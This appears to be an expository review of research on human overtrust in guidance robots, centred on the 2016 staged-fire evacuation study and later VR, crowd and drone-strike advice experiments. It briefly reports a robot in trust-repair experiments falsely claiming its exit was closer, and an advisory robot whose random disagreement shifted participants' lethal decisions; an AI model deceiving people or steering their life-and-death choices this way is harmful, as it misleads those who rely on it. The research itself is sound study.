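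Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, explain why they expected the same in a physical test. In their model, the risk of following a robot is *L* × *p*, where *L* is the loss if it fails and *p* is the chance that it will. People follow the robot as long as the risk is below what they will accept. If the robot has already got lost on the way to a meeting, *p* is higher, and a fire raises *L*, so the model predicts that people will refuse to follow it. The model also fits the difference between the two mazes, since losing a dollar matters less to people than dying, even in a game.

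But the calculation leaves out the danger of evacuating without following the robot. A fire makes every wrong route more dangerous, including one a person chooses alone. Someone who has noticed no other way out may do best to follow even a robot with a poor record.

The team had some reason to think that online results would carry over to a real building. According to Wagner, tests of whether people could understand a robot's gestures gave consistent results on screen, by remote video and in person. But fear may affect people's decisions about which way to run more than their understanding of a gesture. Robinette and colleagues acknowledged that their online participants were presumably safe at home, and that pretending to be in an emergency was unlikely to produce the same adrenaline as a real one.

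The researchers next set out to test trust repair with a real robot in a real building. For that, they needed people to stop trusting the robot after it made a mistake, as online participants had. The volunteers followed it anyway, and Robinette told the Georgia Tech Research Institute, "We absolutely didn't expect this."

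## The staged fire of 2016

Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). It moved the previous year's scenario from a virtual office to a real building. A robot guided each participant to a conference room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A smoke alarm then went off, and the robot pointed to one exit while signs marked another. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in three smaller variants, in which the robot failed more obviously, and most of them followed it too.

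Georgia Tech believed this was the first study of trust between people and robots in an emergency. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research partly funded it.

### Before the alarm

The team recruited volunteers at Georgia Tech, most of them college students, and paid them $10 each. An ethics board approved the experiment, and the university's fire safety office helped run it. Nobody warned the volunteers about an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told the volunteers they would read an article and take a comprehension test on it. The researchers also said they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, which gave the volunteers a reason to notice how well it guided them.

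The robot was a modified Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research robot, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). It was brightly coloured, with white arms that could point and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, though the sign was unlit at first. Wagner explains the arms in his slides by citing the team's earlier gesture tests. In those tests, a robot's movement alone did not tell people where to go, but a changing sign worked well at close range, and people easily understood a robot with several arms. So if a volunteer went the other way in the fire, the team could be fairly sure that he had understood the robot and rejected its advice.

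A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout, a method called a Wizard-of-Oz design. This let the team decide when and how the robot would fail, so that volunteers in the same group saw much the same mistake. It also meant that the robot had no success rate of its own against which to measure the volunteers' trust.

For 13 volunteers, the robot drove straight to the conference room. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. The same kind of mistake had put off most participants in the virtual office. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed.

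### The choice in the corridor

While a volunteer was reading, the researchers used artificial smoke to fill the hallway the volunteer had entered through. The smoke set off a real smoke alarm. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) describes a buzzing sound and a voice repeating "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!"

A volunteer who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot. Red lights now lit the robot, and its arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building that the volunteer had never used. The doorway he had come in by was nearby and had exit signs. He could go where the robot was pointing, leave by the marked doorway, or stay where he was.

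All 26 participants went where the robot pointed. That figure comes from the paper's abstract, while CBS News' *In emergencies, people place too much trust in robots* gives 24. Engadget, drawing on New Scientist, reports that 30 people started, two never left the conference room, and the researchers removed two others from the study. If so, "all 26" means everyone who left the room and completed the test. The two who stayed behind neither followed nor rejected the robot, which they may never have seen in the smoke, but they also failed to evacuate.

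### Three worse robots

Since nobody had refused to follow a robot that got lost, the team tried more serious failures. According to Wagner's slides, five people were tested with a robot that the team called "immobilized" and six with one that gave "incorrect guidance". That leaves five of the study's 42 volunteers for the "broken" robot.

The broken robot stopped moving before the alarm, on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. It still pointed to an exit during the alarm. The immobilized robot instead appeared to break down during the fire, according to Engadget. The last robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and furniture blocked the way in.

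Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. The main experiment accounts for 26 of the followers, so of the 16 people in the variants, 11 followed the robot, two waited, and three used the marked exit.

Robinette, Li and colleagues report that most of the six people shown the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, so at most two of them used the marked exit. Three people used that exit in total, so at least one of them had met the broken or the immobilized robot. According to Georgia Tech, volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The broken robot had made its error earlier, which suggests that all five people who met it followed it and that at least one person refused to follow the immobilized one.

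| How the robot failed | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| It did not fail | 13 | All followed |
| It entered the wrong room and circled twice | 13 | All followed |
| It stopped before the alarm, and an experimenter said it had broken down | 5 | Apparently all followed |
| It broke down during the emergency | 5 | At least one left by the marked exit |
| It pointed into a dark room with no visible exit | 6 | At most two left by the marked exit, and some followed |

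Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who saw any kind of failure (93%) "followed or stood by" the robot, while Robinette's tally implies 26 (90%). The wording matters more than the one-person difference, because people who stood by the robot had not taken its advice. They may have been depending on it for their next instruction, or they may have been unable to decide. Of the 29, 24 (83%) went where the robot pointed.

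The dark room is the study's best test of overtrust because it is the only case in which following the robot would clearly have been a mistake. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, so volunteers would have got out either by following it or by using the marked doorway. Thirteen volunteers had also seen the robot work without a fault, and following a purpose-built guide that has worked so far is not obviously overtrust. The evidence for overtrust therefore comes from the 29 people who saw the robot fail, and it is strongest for the six who saw it point into a dark room.

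### What the volunteers reported

The researchers asked the volunteers whether they had trusted the robot, and 81% answered that following it meant they had. That is 21 of 26 people if the percentage refers to the main experiment. Wagner and colleagues treat this answer with caution because they think the volunteers inferred their trust from what they had done. If they are right, the survey adds little to the observed behaviour, since the answers depended on the behaviour they were meant to explain.

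The main experiment also could not show whether people who trusted the robot more were more likely to follow it. Everyone made the same choice, unlike in the emergency maze, so survey answers could not predict it.

Most volunteers who saw the robot make a mistake recognised the mistake but still followed the robot. Some participants in the early online pilots had not recognised such mistakes.

Wagner and colleagues report that many participants focused almost entirely on the robot and did not notice the exit sign. These participants would still have known of one other way out, the doorway they had entered through shortly before, but they may not have thought of it while the alarm was sounding. Wagner and colleagues concede that someone who does not realise he has a choice may not meet their definition of trust, which requires an alternative.

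Some volunteers gave the robot's sign as a reason for following it, according to Engadget. The paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, describes the result as concerning because people seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after seeing it fail.

The volunteers gave the fire low scores for realism, although Wagner reports a noticeable change on a scale of confusion. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger. A person who thinks the fire is staged needs very little trust to follow a robot down a corridor, and may do so because he assumes the researchers want him to.

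Wagner and colleagues point out that people followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. This suggests that disbelief in the emergency doesn't fully explain their behavior, but it doesn't show how the people who found it realistic would have behaved in a real fire. No ethics board would let researchers test that by putting participants in danger.

### How much 26 out of 26 can show

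All 26 volunteers followed the robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.8% to 100% for the share of similar people who would follow it. If the true share were 86.8%, the chance of all 26 following would be 0.868 to the power of 26, or 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. The result is therefore compatible with about one person in eight refusing. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a share of 95.28%, within this interval, from a later experiment in a physical building.

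The same calculation gives wider intervals for smaller groups.

| Group | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 of 26 followed | 87% to 100% |
| Main experiment, counting the two who reportedly never left the room as not following | 26 of 28 followed | 76% to 99% |
| After poor guidance | 13 of 13 followed | 75% to 100% |
| Broken robot, if all five followed | 5 of 5 followed | 48% to 100% |
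| All three variants together | 11 of 16 followed | 41% to 89% |
| Dark room, if two used the marked exit | 4 of 6 did not use it | 22% to 96% |

The last row shows how little the variants can establish. The paper is right that most of the six people did not take the safe way out, but in so small a group that result would not be surprising even if most people would have taken it. The dark-room variant does show that some people will head for a blocked, unlit room on a robot's instructions when they could leave by a marked door, since even a few volunteers included some who did. A fire service could not use it to estimate how many of a building's occupants would do the same.

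These intervals also account only for chance variation in who took part. They apply to other people only if the volunteers resemble them, and the volunteers were mostly students at a technical university who had signed up for a robot study. Older office workers might be more or less wary of the robot, and a larger sample of students would not show which.

The comparison between good and poor guidance supports the conclusion that the robot's mistake did not stop people from following it, but does not show that the mistake had no effect on their trust. All 13 people in each group followed, so the measured effect was zero. With groups this small, however, the true effect could be a drop of up to about 23 percentage points, by a standard method for comparing two proportions. The experiment also could not record a loss of trust too small to stop someone from following. A volunteer who thought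 much less of the robot after watching it circle a room might still have followed it, and would have counted the same as someone with no doubts. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect.

Chance cannot explain the contrast with the virtual office, where 24% of participants followed the robot after it had taken a detour. If the true rate in the building were the same, the probability that all 13 participants would follow it would be about one in 100 million. People also followed the robot that never failed more often in the building than online. At its online rate of 71%, all 13 participants would follow it in about one of every 80 experiments. Something about the physical experiment made people more willing to follow both robots.

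The cause of the difference is harder to establish because the two experiments differed in many ways. The online participants had an average age of about 32, earned $2 and controlled a character with a keyboard under a 30-second deadline. The people in the building were mostly students, earned $10 and had a physical robot in front of them. Georgia Tech contrasts the staged fire with simulations that lacked a realistic emergency, which suggests that the emergency caused the difference. But the robot's physical presence and the participants changed along with the smoke and the alarm, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

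### The missing comparison groups

The study's most important omission is a control group without a robot. Sending some volunteers into the same smoke with no guide would have shown how many took the marked doorway. Wagner's slides cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the finding that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, so most of these volunteers would probably have done so. But smoke filled the hallway that led from that door, and some people might have turned away from it towards the back of the building even without a robot. The robot's effect is the difference between the share of people who went towards the back with the robot and the share who would have gone there without it, and the study measured only the first.

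A comparison group with a different guide would have shown how far the result was specific to robots. The researchers could have placed a lit arrow or a person in a high-visibility jacket in the corridor, pointing to the same back exit. If everyone had followed the arrow too, the finding would be about conspicuous directions in an emergency. If participants had followed the person only when that person had guided them well earlier, this would suggest that people forgive mistakes in a machine that they would hold against a human.

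The study also had no group in which the faulty robot asked people to follow it to the back exit without smoke or an alarm. Such a group would have tested the effect of the emergency directly. If volunteers had refused to follow the robot in calm conditions but followed it in smoke, that would have confirmed that urgency overrides a bad record. The comparison with the virtual office is only weak evidence for this. The team also did not test people who first met the robot after the alarm had started. All 26 volunteers had already followed it once, because the task required it, and those it had led astray had still reached the right room.

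That last detail makes the failure harder to interpret. A volunteer whom the robot has led into the wrong room and round in circles has a reason to distrust it, but he may also be less sure of where he is, and so need a guide more than someone who walked straight in. If the detour lowered trust and raised the need for help, the two effects could have cancelled out. The trials with the broken robot avoid part of this problem, because that robot stopped instead of wandering, but they involved only five people.

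In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner lists three influences that the earlier work had not explored: people's prior attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency, and how human the robot looked. Any of them could change the result. For instance, a person who can see that the fire is between him and the entrance has a better reason to follow a robot to the back exit than a person who can see only smoke.

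Filling these gaps with staged fires would be slow. Each session in the building tested one decision and required smoke, an alarm, a hidden operator and a volunteer who did not know what was coming. A team would need about 140 volunteers in each group, more than ten times as many as Robinette and his colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85% in the share of people who follow the robot. Wagner calls such experiments daunting to run, and his group has been building a virtual reality system as an alternative.

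## Why people followed the robot, and what later studies add

In *Conceptualizing Overtrust in Robots*, a 2017 chapter in a book edited by Lawless and colleagues, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tried to explain why people followed the robot in the staged fire. Most people in the virtual office had abandoned a robot that got lost, while everyone in the main experiment in the real building followed one. The staged fire compared a robot that guided people well with robots that failed, but it had no groups, such as one with an unlabelled robot, designed to separate the possible explanations. The team therefore had to rely on the volunteers' reports, the small variants with worse robots, and its online experiments.

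### Two ways to trust too much

The chapter's model comes from game theory. An investor decides whether to hand money to a partner, who can then return a share of the proceeds or keep everything. The investor needs trust because he could lose his money, the partner's choice decides whether he does, and he was free not to invest. An evacuee choosing whether to follow a robot is in a similar position. By following it, she makes her safety depend on whether the robot is right, which wouldn't matter to her if she found her own way out.

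Robinette and his co-authors define overtrust as accepting too much risk in the belief that the other party will reduce it. Their formula for the risk of following a robot is *L* × *p*, where *L* is the loss if the robot fails and *p* is the chance that it will fail. People can overtrust the robot by underestimating either one. In the chapter's "Case 1", they underestimate *p* because they believe the robot will guide them well despite evidence that it won't. In "Case 2", they underestimate *L* because they believe little will happen to them if the robot fails. A robot that announced its own faults might correct a person's estimate of *p*, but it wouldn't correct the estimate of *L* for someone who thinks the fire is a drill.

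The volunteers who did not believe in the fire were right, because the smoke came from a machine and a wrong turn would have delayed them by a few minutes. The chapter nevertheless treats them as having underestimated the danger. Their behaviour is evidence of overtrust only if they would have done the same in a real fire.

The model also assumes that people estimate the risk, but someone who heads for the first bright object she sees may not have formed any opinion about the robot or the danger.

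### Five explanations

Several explanations fit the basic result, and more than one may be true of the same person. They differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Why the volunteer follows | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Superior knowledge | She assumes that the robot knows more about the fire or the building than she does | She stops following when she learns that it is faulty |
| Authority | She takes the robot to speak for whoever runs the building | Official labels, lights and uniforms attract more followers |
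| Irrelevant error | She does not hold a mistake on the way to a meeting against an emergency guide | Errors before the alarm have no effect, but errors during it do |
| Visible cue | Under stress, she goes where the most conspicuous object points | She misses the exit sign, and would follow a large lit arrow just as readily |
| Cooperation | She does not believe in the fire and does what she thinks the researchers want | She shows little urgency, and would follow the robot without an alarm |

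### What people knew about the robot's faults

The chapter for Lawless and colleagues describes the three variants. The broken robot spun round at a corner and pointed at the corner before an experimenter announced that it was broken "again". All five people followed it in the emergency. The immobilized robot had also failed before the alarm, not during the fire as Engadget reported. It stopped near the start, and the experimenter made a similar announcement. It stayed there for the rest of the session, pointing to the back exit with its emergency lights off, and four of five people followed its directions.

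The robot that pointed into the dark room had earlier broken down in the same way, with the same announcement. Two of the six people who met it squeezed past the furniture into the room. Two others waited beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them several minutes later. The remaining two took the marked exit.

All 16 people in these variants had therefore heard from a member of the research team that the robot was broken, and 11 followed it anyway. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that people followed the robot because they thought it was well informed. A volunteer might still have thought that a robot with a faulty drive could have information about where the fire was. One of the men who entered the dark room thought the robot was guiding him to safety even after the experimenter had told him the exit was in another direction.

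The counts seem to support the idea that people disregard errors made before an emergency. All 18 people whose robot had failed only before the alarm followed it, compared with six of the 11 whose robot was still visibly failing during it. If the timing made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that all five people who did not follow the robot were among those 11. But four of the five came from the dark-room variant, so the difference may only show that people are reluctant to enter a blocked, unlit room. People in the virtual office also saw the robot's mistake before the alarm, and it deterred most of them from following it. If people disregard earlier errors, it is unclear why the same detour mattered in the virtual office but not in the real building.

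### Official robots and official signs

The team had put the "Emergency Guide Robot" sign on the robot to make it trustworthy. Since many volunteers gave the sign as a reason for following, the chapter suggests repeating the experiment without it.

The online test of robots against exit signs offers a partial check on whether people follow robots that look authoritative. It used three designs: a small wheeled robot with a screen that flashed written directions and arrows, a robot with arms in place of the screen, and a humanoid. At each of five junctions, the robot and the exit sign pointed in opposite directions. Some participants thought the robots, especially the humanoid, looked like authority figures, and one at first took them for police officers. If this attracted followers, the humanoid should have done well, but it had the lowest following rate, 53%, compared with 77% for the robot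 with the screen. The differences between the designs were not statistically significant.

Exit signs are official too, and one participant chose them because "People wouldn't put up signs that pointed the wrong way." Authority can explain why someone follows a labelled robot when she sees no other guidance, but not why she would choose the robot over an official sign she had seen.

Of the 42 volunteers in the building, 32 (76%) said they had not noticed the exit sign behind the robot. If the other ten all saw it, at least five of them still followed the robot, because only five people in the whole study did not.

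The online test supports the same conclusion. The correlation between noticing and following was 0.59 for the exit signs and 0.39 for the robots. Following may have caused some of the noticing, because a person who walks towards a sign gets a better look at it. People also seem to miss signs without being under stress, since these participants missed them while sitting at a computer.

### Did the smoke frighten anyone?

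In their chapter, Robinette and his co-authors attribute the different results in the virtual office and the building to people's state of mind. Online participants knew that nothing could hurt them, so they could reason about the best exit. Volunteers in the building could not be certain they were safe until the researchers debriefed them. Robinette's team argues that these volunteers therefore reacted instead of deliberating, and took the first good solution they saw. Almost half of them reacted physically to the smoke, for example by stepping back in surprise.

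Other results are hard to reconcile with this account. A significantly larger share of the online participants than of the volunteers in the building said they had felt motivated during the emergency. Most of the volunteers did not think the emergency was real. The two people who stood beside a stationary robot for several minutes did not act as if they thought the building was on fire. Nobody went to ask another person for help. According to the chapter, this suggests that people were not counting on the researchers to rescue them, but it could equally mean that they saw no danger.

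A wish to cooperate fits these results better. The researchers had said they were testing how well the robot guided people, so a volunteer who suspected the alarm was part of the study could obviously help by following the robot. Online participants also knew they were in an experiment, and most of them still stopped following the robot after it got lost. But they had no researcher in the building to please, and a countdown gave them a reason to choose well.

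The chapter proposes an experiment to help separate these explanations. Volunteers in a real building would act as if there were an emergency while a visible clock timed their escape. If they avoided the faulty robot as online participants had, the difference between the earlier online and in-person results would come more from what people thought their task was than from the robot's physical presence.

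### When a crowd runs the other way

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) added other people to the scenario. A robot guided online participants to a meeting room, either with or without mistakes. When an emergency interrupted their task there, participants could follow guidance to an exit on the right. Some also saw a crowd running to the left.

The experiment compared "shepherding", in which one robot led the participant all the way out, with "handoffs", in which robots stood at junctions and each pointed the way to the next. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) gives the shares of participants who followed.

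| What the participant had seen | Shepherding | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd | Less than 12% | 3% |

With shepherding, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by at least 33 when there was one. People seem to count a robot's earlier mistakes against it mainly when they can see an alternative. This would help explain why volunteers followed the robot in the staged fire, where most had not noticed the exit sign and there was no crowd to suggest another route.

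The result also shows that the robot's authority was limited. If people had thought it spoke for the building's managers or knew where the fire was, fewer of them should have left it to follow a group of fellow evacuees. The experiment does not establish whether people followed the running crowd because it was conspicuous or because some of its members might have seen the fire.

In a related simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that participants were more likely to follow a robot's directions when the crowd was moving differently if the robot explained itself.

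Wagner warns about questionnaires because recordings of participants' movements often contradicted what they said they had done. Some people set off towards the robot's exit before turning to follow the crowd. The warning applies to most of the evidence about why people followed the robot in 2016, which also comes from questionnaires.

### Later evacuations in a real building

Wagner's group, by then at Pennsylvania State University, later staged more evacuations with physical robots. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) describe one condition in detail in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*. They recruited 14 people aged 20 to 65 and paid them $50 each. A remotely operated robot led each person to a cubicle to read an article. Four minutes later, without warning, an experimenter set off smoke alarms. The robot gestured towards the door and led the person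 to a distant exit they had never used, although the nearer entrance also had an exit sign.

Twelve of the 14 people followed the robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 98%. The robot made no mistake in the procedure as described, so the result shows reliance but is not evidence of overtrust.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, which appears to cover the wider experiment, reports on 112 people, about 95% of whom followed. Some evacuated alone and others in groups, and the team compared two approaches to guidance. People waited equally long before leaving in all conditions, but they got out faster with a multi-robot approach. Shepherding had produced the faster evacuations online.

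The high overall share is also hard to reconcile with the online results for handoffs, where at most 27% of people followed robots that pointed from fixed positions. If only about one person in 20 refused across the whole physical experiment, multi-robot guidance must have worked far better there, unless very few people encountered it. People therefore seem more willing to follow robots in buildings than on a screen, even when the robot has done nothing wrong. An explanation of the 2016 result based only on how people forgive mistakes would leave out this difference.

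Nearly all of this evidence comes from Wagner and his collaborators. In 2021, Wagner knew of only one study outside his own research, by Boukas and colleagues, that had tested a physical evacuation robot with human participants. Their robot shortened evacuation times but influenced only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. That is far from 95%, so a figure from one study may not hold for a different building, robot or crowd.

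### How real should a false alarm be?

Wagner argues that evacuation researchers can't make the usual assumption that laboratory results carry over to ordinary life. People in danger are tense and confused, and may react to a robot without considering how well it performs. A design that works on calm volunteers could increase the risk to real evacuees, so he wants researchers to include experiments with real robots in real buildings.

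An unconvincing simulated emergency produces data of doubtful value, but a convincing one may cause participants to panic and hurt themselves. An ethics board also has to approve the deception. On a campus, word that the alarm is fake may spread to future volunteers, so Wagner advises running the whole experiment within a few days and nights. He proposes using large online or virtual reality studies to find the factors that matter, then testing the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments. His group's attempts to confirm its online findings in physical experiments had produced mixed results.

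*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes a procedure meant to be a middle ground. A participant talks to a physical robot, then puts on a headset and sees virtual copies of the robot and the room. Special footwear lets the participant walk through virtual buildings while seated. Before any emergency, the robot asks the participant to lead it out of a building by any exit. This step teaches participants that they can choose their own way out, which people in the staged fire may not have realised.

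The robot later makes two obvious navigation errors before either a fire breaks out or a gunman enters. In the shooting, a participant who follows the robot hides in a room with it. The robot then makes another error and heads back towards where the gunman left. No ethics board would allow a physical experiment in which a robot led someone towards an apparent killer. The headset also records where people look, so researchers could tell whether they saw an exit sign without asking them. Virtual reality removes the danger of falls and crushes, but the screams, gunshots and collapsing bystanders have to be frightening to serve their purpose, so they could still distress people.

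*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested whether people behave in virtual reality as they do in a real building. The preregistered study recreated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in which a robot led people past nearer exits to a distant one. People's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical experiment.

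People in virtual reality apparently choose much as they would in a real building, even though they know the flames can't burn them. This is a problem for the idea that people follow robots in buildings because they can't be sure they are safe. Being surrounded by the scene, with a robot close by and a researcher in the room, may matter more than fear. But the robot made no errors in the replicated procedure, so it is still unknown whether people in virtual reality would also tolerate a robot that had just got lost.

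Visibility and cooperation have the most support among the five explanations. Most volunteers did not see the other way out, and few seem to have thought they were in danger. The robot's label probably also made it look like the right thing to follow. If people followed the robot mainly because they had not seen the other way out, they would do the same in a real fire, perhaps more often, because smoke hides signs. If they were mainly cooperating with the experiment, fewer people would follow a robot in a real fire than did in the 2016 experiment.

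### Predicting where people will walk

Researchers also want simulated evacuees that behave like real people, so that they can test robots in many buildings and kinds of fire. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) planned to build them from video of volunteers, and had recorded nearly 70. They wanted to estimate, for example, how long a school would take to empty if robots guided the pupils. They also intended to record what people do when a robot changes its directions halfway, or when actors in the same corridor ignore the robot. The test with actors would bring the crowd experiment into a real building.

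Nayyar, Paik and colleagues built such a model from their 12 followers. It uses the positions of a person and the robot to predict where the person will be a quarter of a second later. They trained it on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each person, and the average error was 9.9 centimetres. Someone walking at an ordinary pace of about 1.3 metres per second covers about 33 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so the model does better than assuming the person stands still. The average error was 6.7 metres in a larger simulated building that the model had not been trained on.

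The researchers left out the two people who did not follow the robot. The model therefore predicts how a follower will move but not who will refuse to follow, which is what a designer worried about overtrust most needs to know.

*PA-SaR*, a computer model by Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), simulates robots searching for victims and leading them out. In the simulations, adaptive guidance rescued more victims than continuous leading did, but the researchers found no improvement in the victims' trust and no fall in deaths. The victims were software that followed the researchers' assumptions about trust, so the result can inform a robot's tactics but doesn't show whether a frightened person would respond in the same way.

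### Should robots guide people at all?

Wagner thinks evacuation robots could save lives because alarms and signs often fail to get people out. He notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 World Trade Center evacuation began, and that announcements during the 2001 attack told people to return to their desks. An exit sign keeps pointing to its door even when fire has blocked the way. A robot could persuade people to start moving and direct them away from a crowded or blocked exit.

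For this, he wants the robot to be authoritative, with beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands. He rules out threats, and he thinks lying to gain compliance is generally unethical. By that standard, a robot should not claim its exit is closer when it isn't, as one did in the trust-repair experiments. His principles begin with "do no harm". He would rather have no evacuation robots than ones that might increase the risk to evacuees, and would allow only robots that their developers had shown to be safe. He also expects them to need regular testing, probably every year, since a robot with an old map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

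On this view, a robot should be given authority only after testing, before anyone has to rely on it. The standard has to be high because a robot with more authority is followed by more people, whether it is right or wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose that 80 people in 100 would escape a fire on their own, and that 95% follow a robot whatever happens. Everyone who follows it escapes when it is right, and nobody who follows it escapes when it is wrong. If the robot is right in 90 fires out of 100, about 90 people in 100 escape on average. If it is right in only 75, about 75 escape, which is fewer than with no robot, and making the robot more commanding would cause more deaths.

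Robinette and his co-authors, in their chapter for Lawless and colleagues, propose that the robot communicate its own errors so that people can trust it less when it is wrong. If the robot that is right in 90 fires out of 100 could recognise its failures and warn people, and half of its followers then left to find their own way, about 93 people in 100 would escape instead of 90.

A robot can warn people about its own error only if it detects the error, and a robot with a faulty map may not. People also have to heed the warning. The chapter suggests that because short messages can raise trust, they can probably lower it too. But 11 of 16 people followed a robot even after an experimenter told them plainly that it had broken down, and a robot's warning about itself may do no better. The chapter also questions whether frightened evacuees would obey a robot that told them to stop following it.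 It is similarly uncertain whether explanations would help, because they have not been tested on a robot that is wrong. The simulation with a crowd showed that explanations increase following, but for trust to be calibrated, a bad explanation should reduce it.

Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue instead that robots should keep out of the way. They accept that guidance can help disoriented people, but think that legal liability and the difficulty of managing trust largely rule robots out as authoritative guides. They cite the staged fire as evidence that people might follow a malfunctioning robot into danger. They also point out that when a robot fails to meet expectations, trust takes time to recover even if the robot explains itself.

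Zhou and colleagues were concerned with robots that already share corridors with people. These robots usually stop when they meet a crowd, and several stationary robots can obstruct a narrow passage. The researchers had 56 people escape from a virtual hotel along a corridor 2.2 metres wide that also contained four robots. The robots behaved in one of four ways, and each participant ranked the four behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

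| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Moved aside, into a niche in the wall if the corridor had any | 1.29 |
| Moved along the edge of the corridor with the evacuee | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest route down the middle | 3.55 |

When the corridor had niches, robots that moved aside left a minimum gap of 1.66 metres between themselves and the person, compared with 0.81 metres when it had none. Participants also felt more delayed by robots moving along the edge when there were empty niches the robots could have used, although the participants' recorded movements showed no such difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a competent robot to use the space available.

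The experiment compared ways for a robot to yield and did not test a robot that guided people. Its results can help in choosing how a robot should yield, but the case against guiding depends on the arguments about liability and trust. Each participant was the only evacuee, was between 18 and 34, and faced no real danger.

The two proposals could apply to the same machine. Wagner imagines robots that clean hallway floors until an alarm sounds and then drive to a junction to direct people, whereas Zhou and colleagues would send them into the nearest niche. A robot in a niche can't lead anyone into a dead end, but it also can't get someone who is still at her desk to leave. Keeping robots out of the way may not always prevent overtrust. People followed the 2016 robot partly because it was the most conspicuous thing in the corridor, and some might follow a cleaning robot along the wall, assuming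 it was heading for an exit.

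## Experiments on threat identification and drone strikes, 2023 to 2026

In the staged fire, volunteers who trusted the robot too much put only themselves at risk. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers on that experiment, later helped test whether people would also follow a robot when a mistake would kill someone else. In that study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone while a robot advised them.

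### A robot that disagreed at random

In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick for enemies and four a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and she had to remember which it had carried. She gave a first answer and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. The robot agreed or disagreed, and she could keep or change her answer. After the robot commented on her choice, she decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw, and was not told whether she had been right.

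The robot could not see the photographs, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds regardless of the correct answer. It had introduced itself as a machine programmed to process such images, but warned that it could make mistakes and that participants had to make the decisions themselves. The researchers had also shown them pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants were told that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths too, so they could not protect the innocent by never firing.

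The team ran the experiment first with students in a laboratory and then with a broader group online.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against first answer in the decision to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
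| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), reports that final choices fell from about 70% correct to about 50%, but it omits that this fall applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so the students' final accuracy over all rounds was about 63%.

The students gave up about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, assuming their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall. Holbrook and colleagues also report that participants in the second study changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but that study's averages are hard to reconcile with this. If participants had changed 67.3% of their answers at random, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct, more than the 41.3% reported. The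 averages fit this tendency only if participants' first answers were unusually accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

In both studies, people were less willing to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. Operators may therefore be somewhat less likely to follow faulty advice to strike than faulty advice not to strike.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first study, some students sat with a life-sized humanoid robot that turned, gestured and changed its facial expression, while others saw the same robot projected on a wall. Both versions had about the same influence. The second study compared the on-screen humanoid with a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, and with a silent version of the box that showed its verdicts as text. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking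 box and 65.1% with the silent one. Conversation seems to have raised the rate by a few percentage points, and a humanlike body does not seem to have raised it further.

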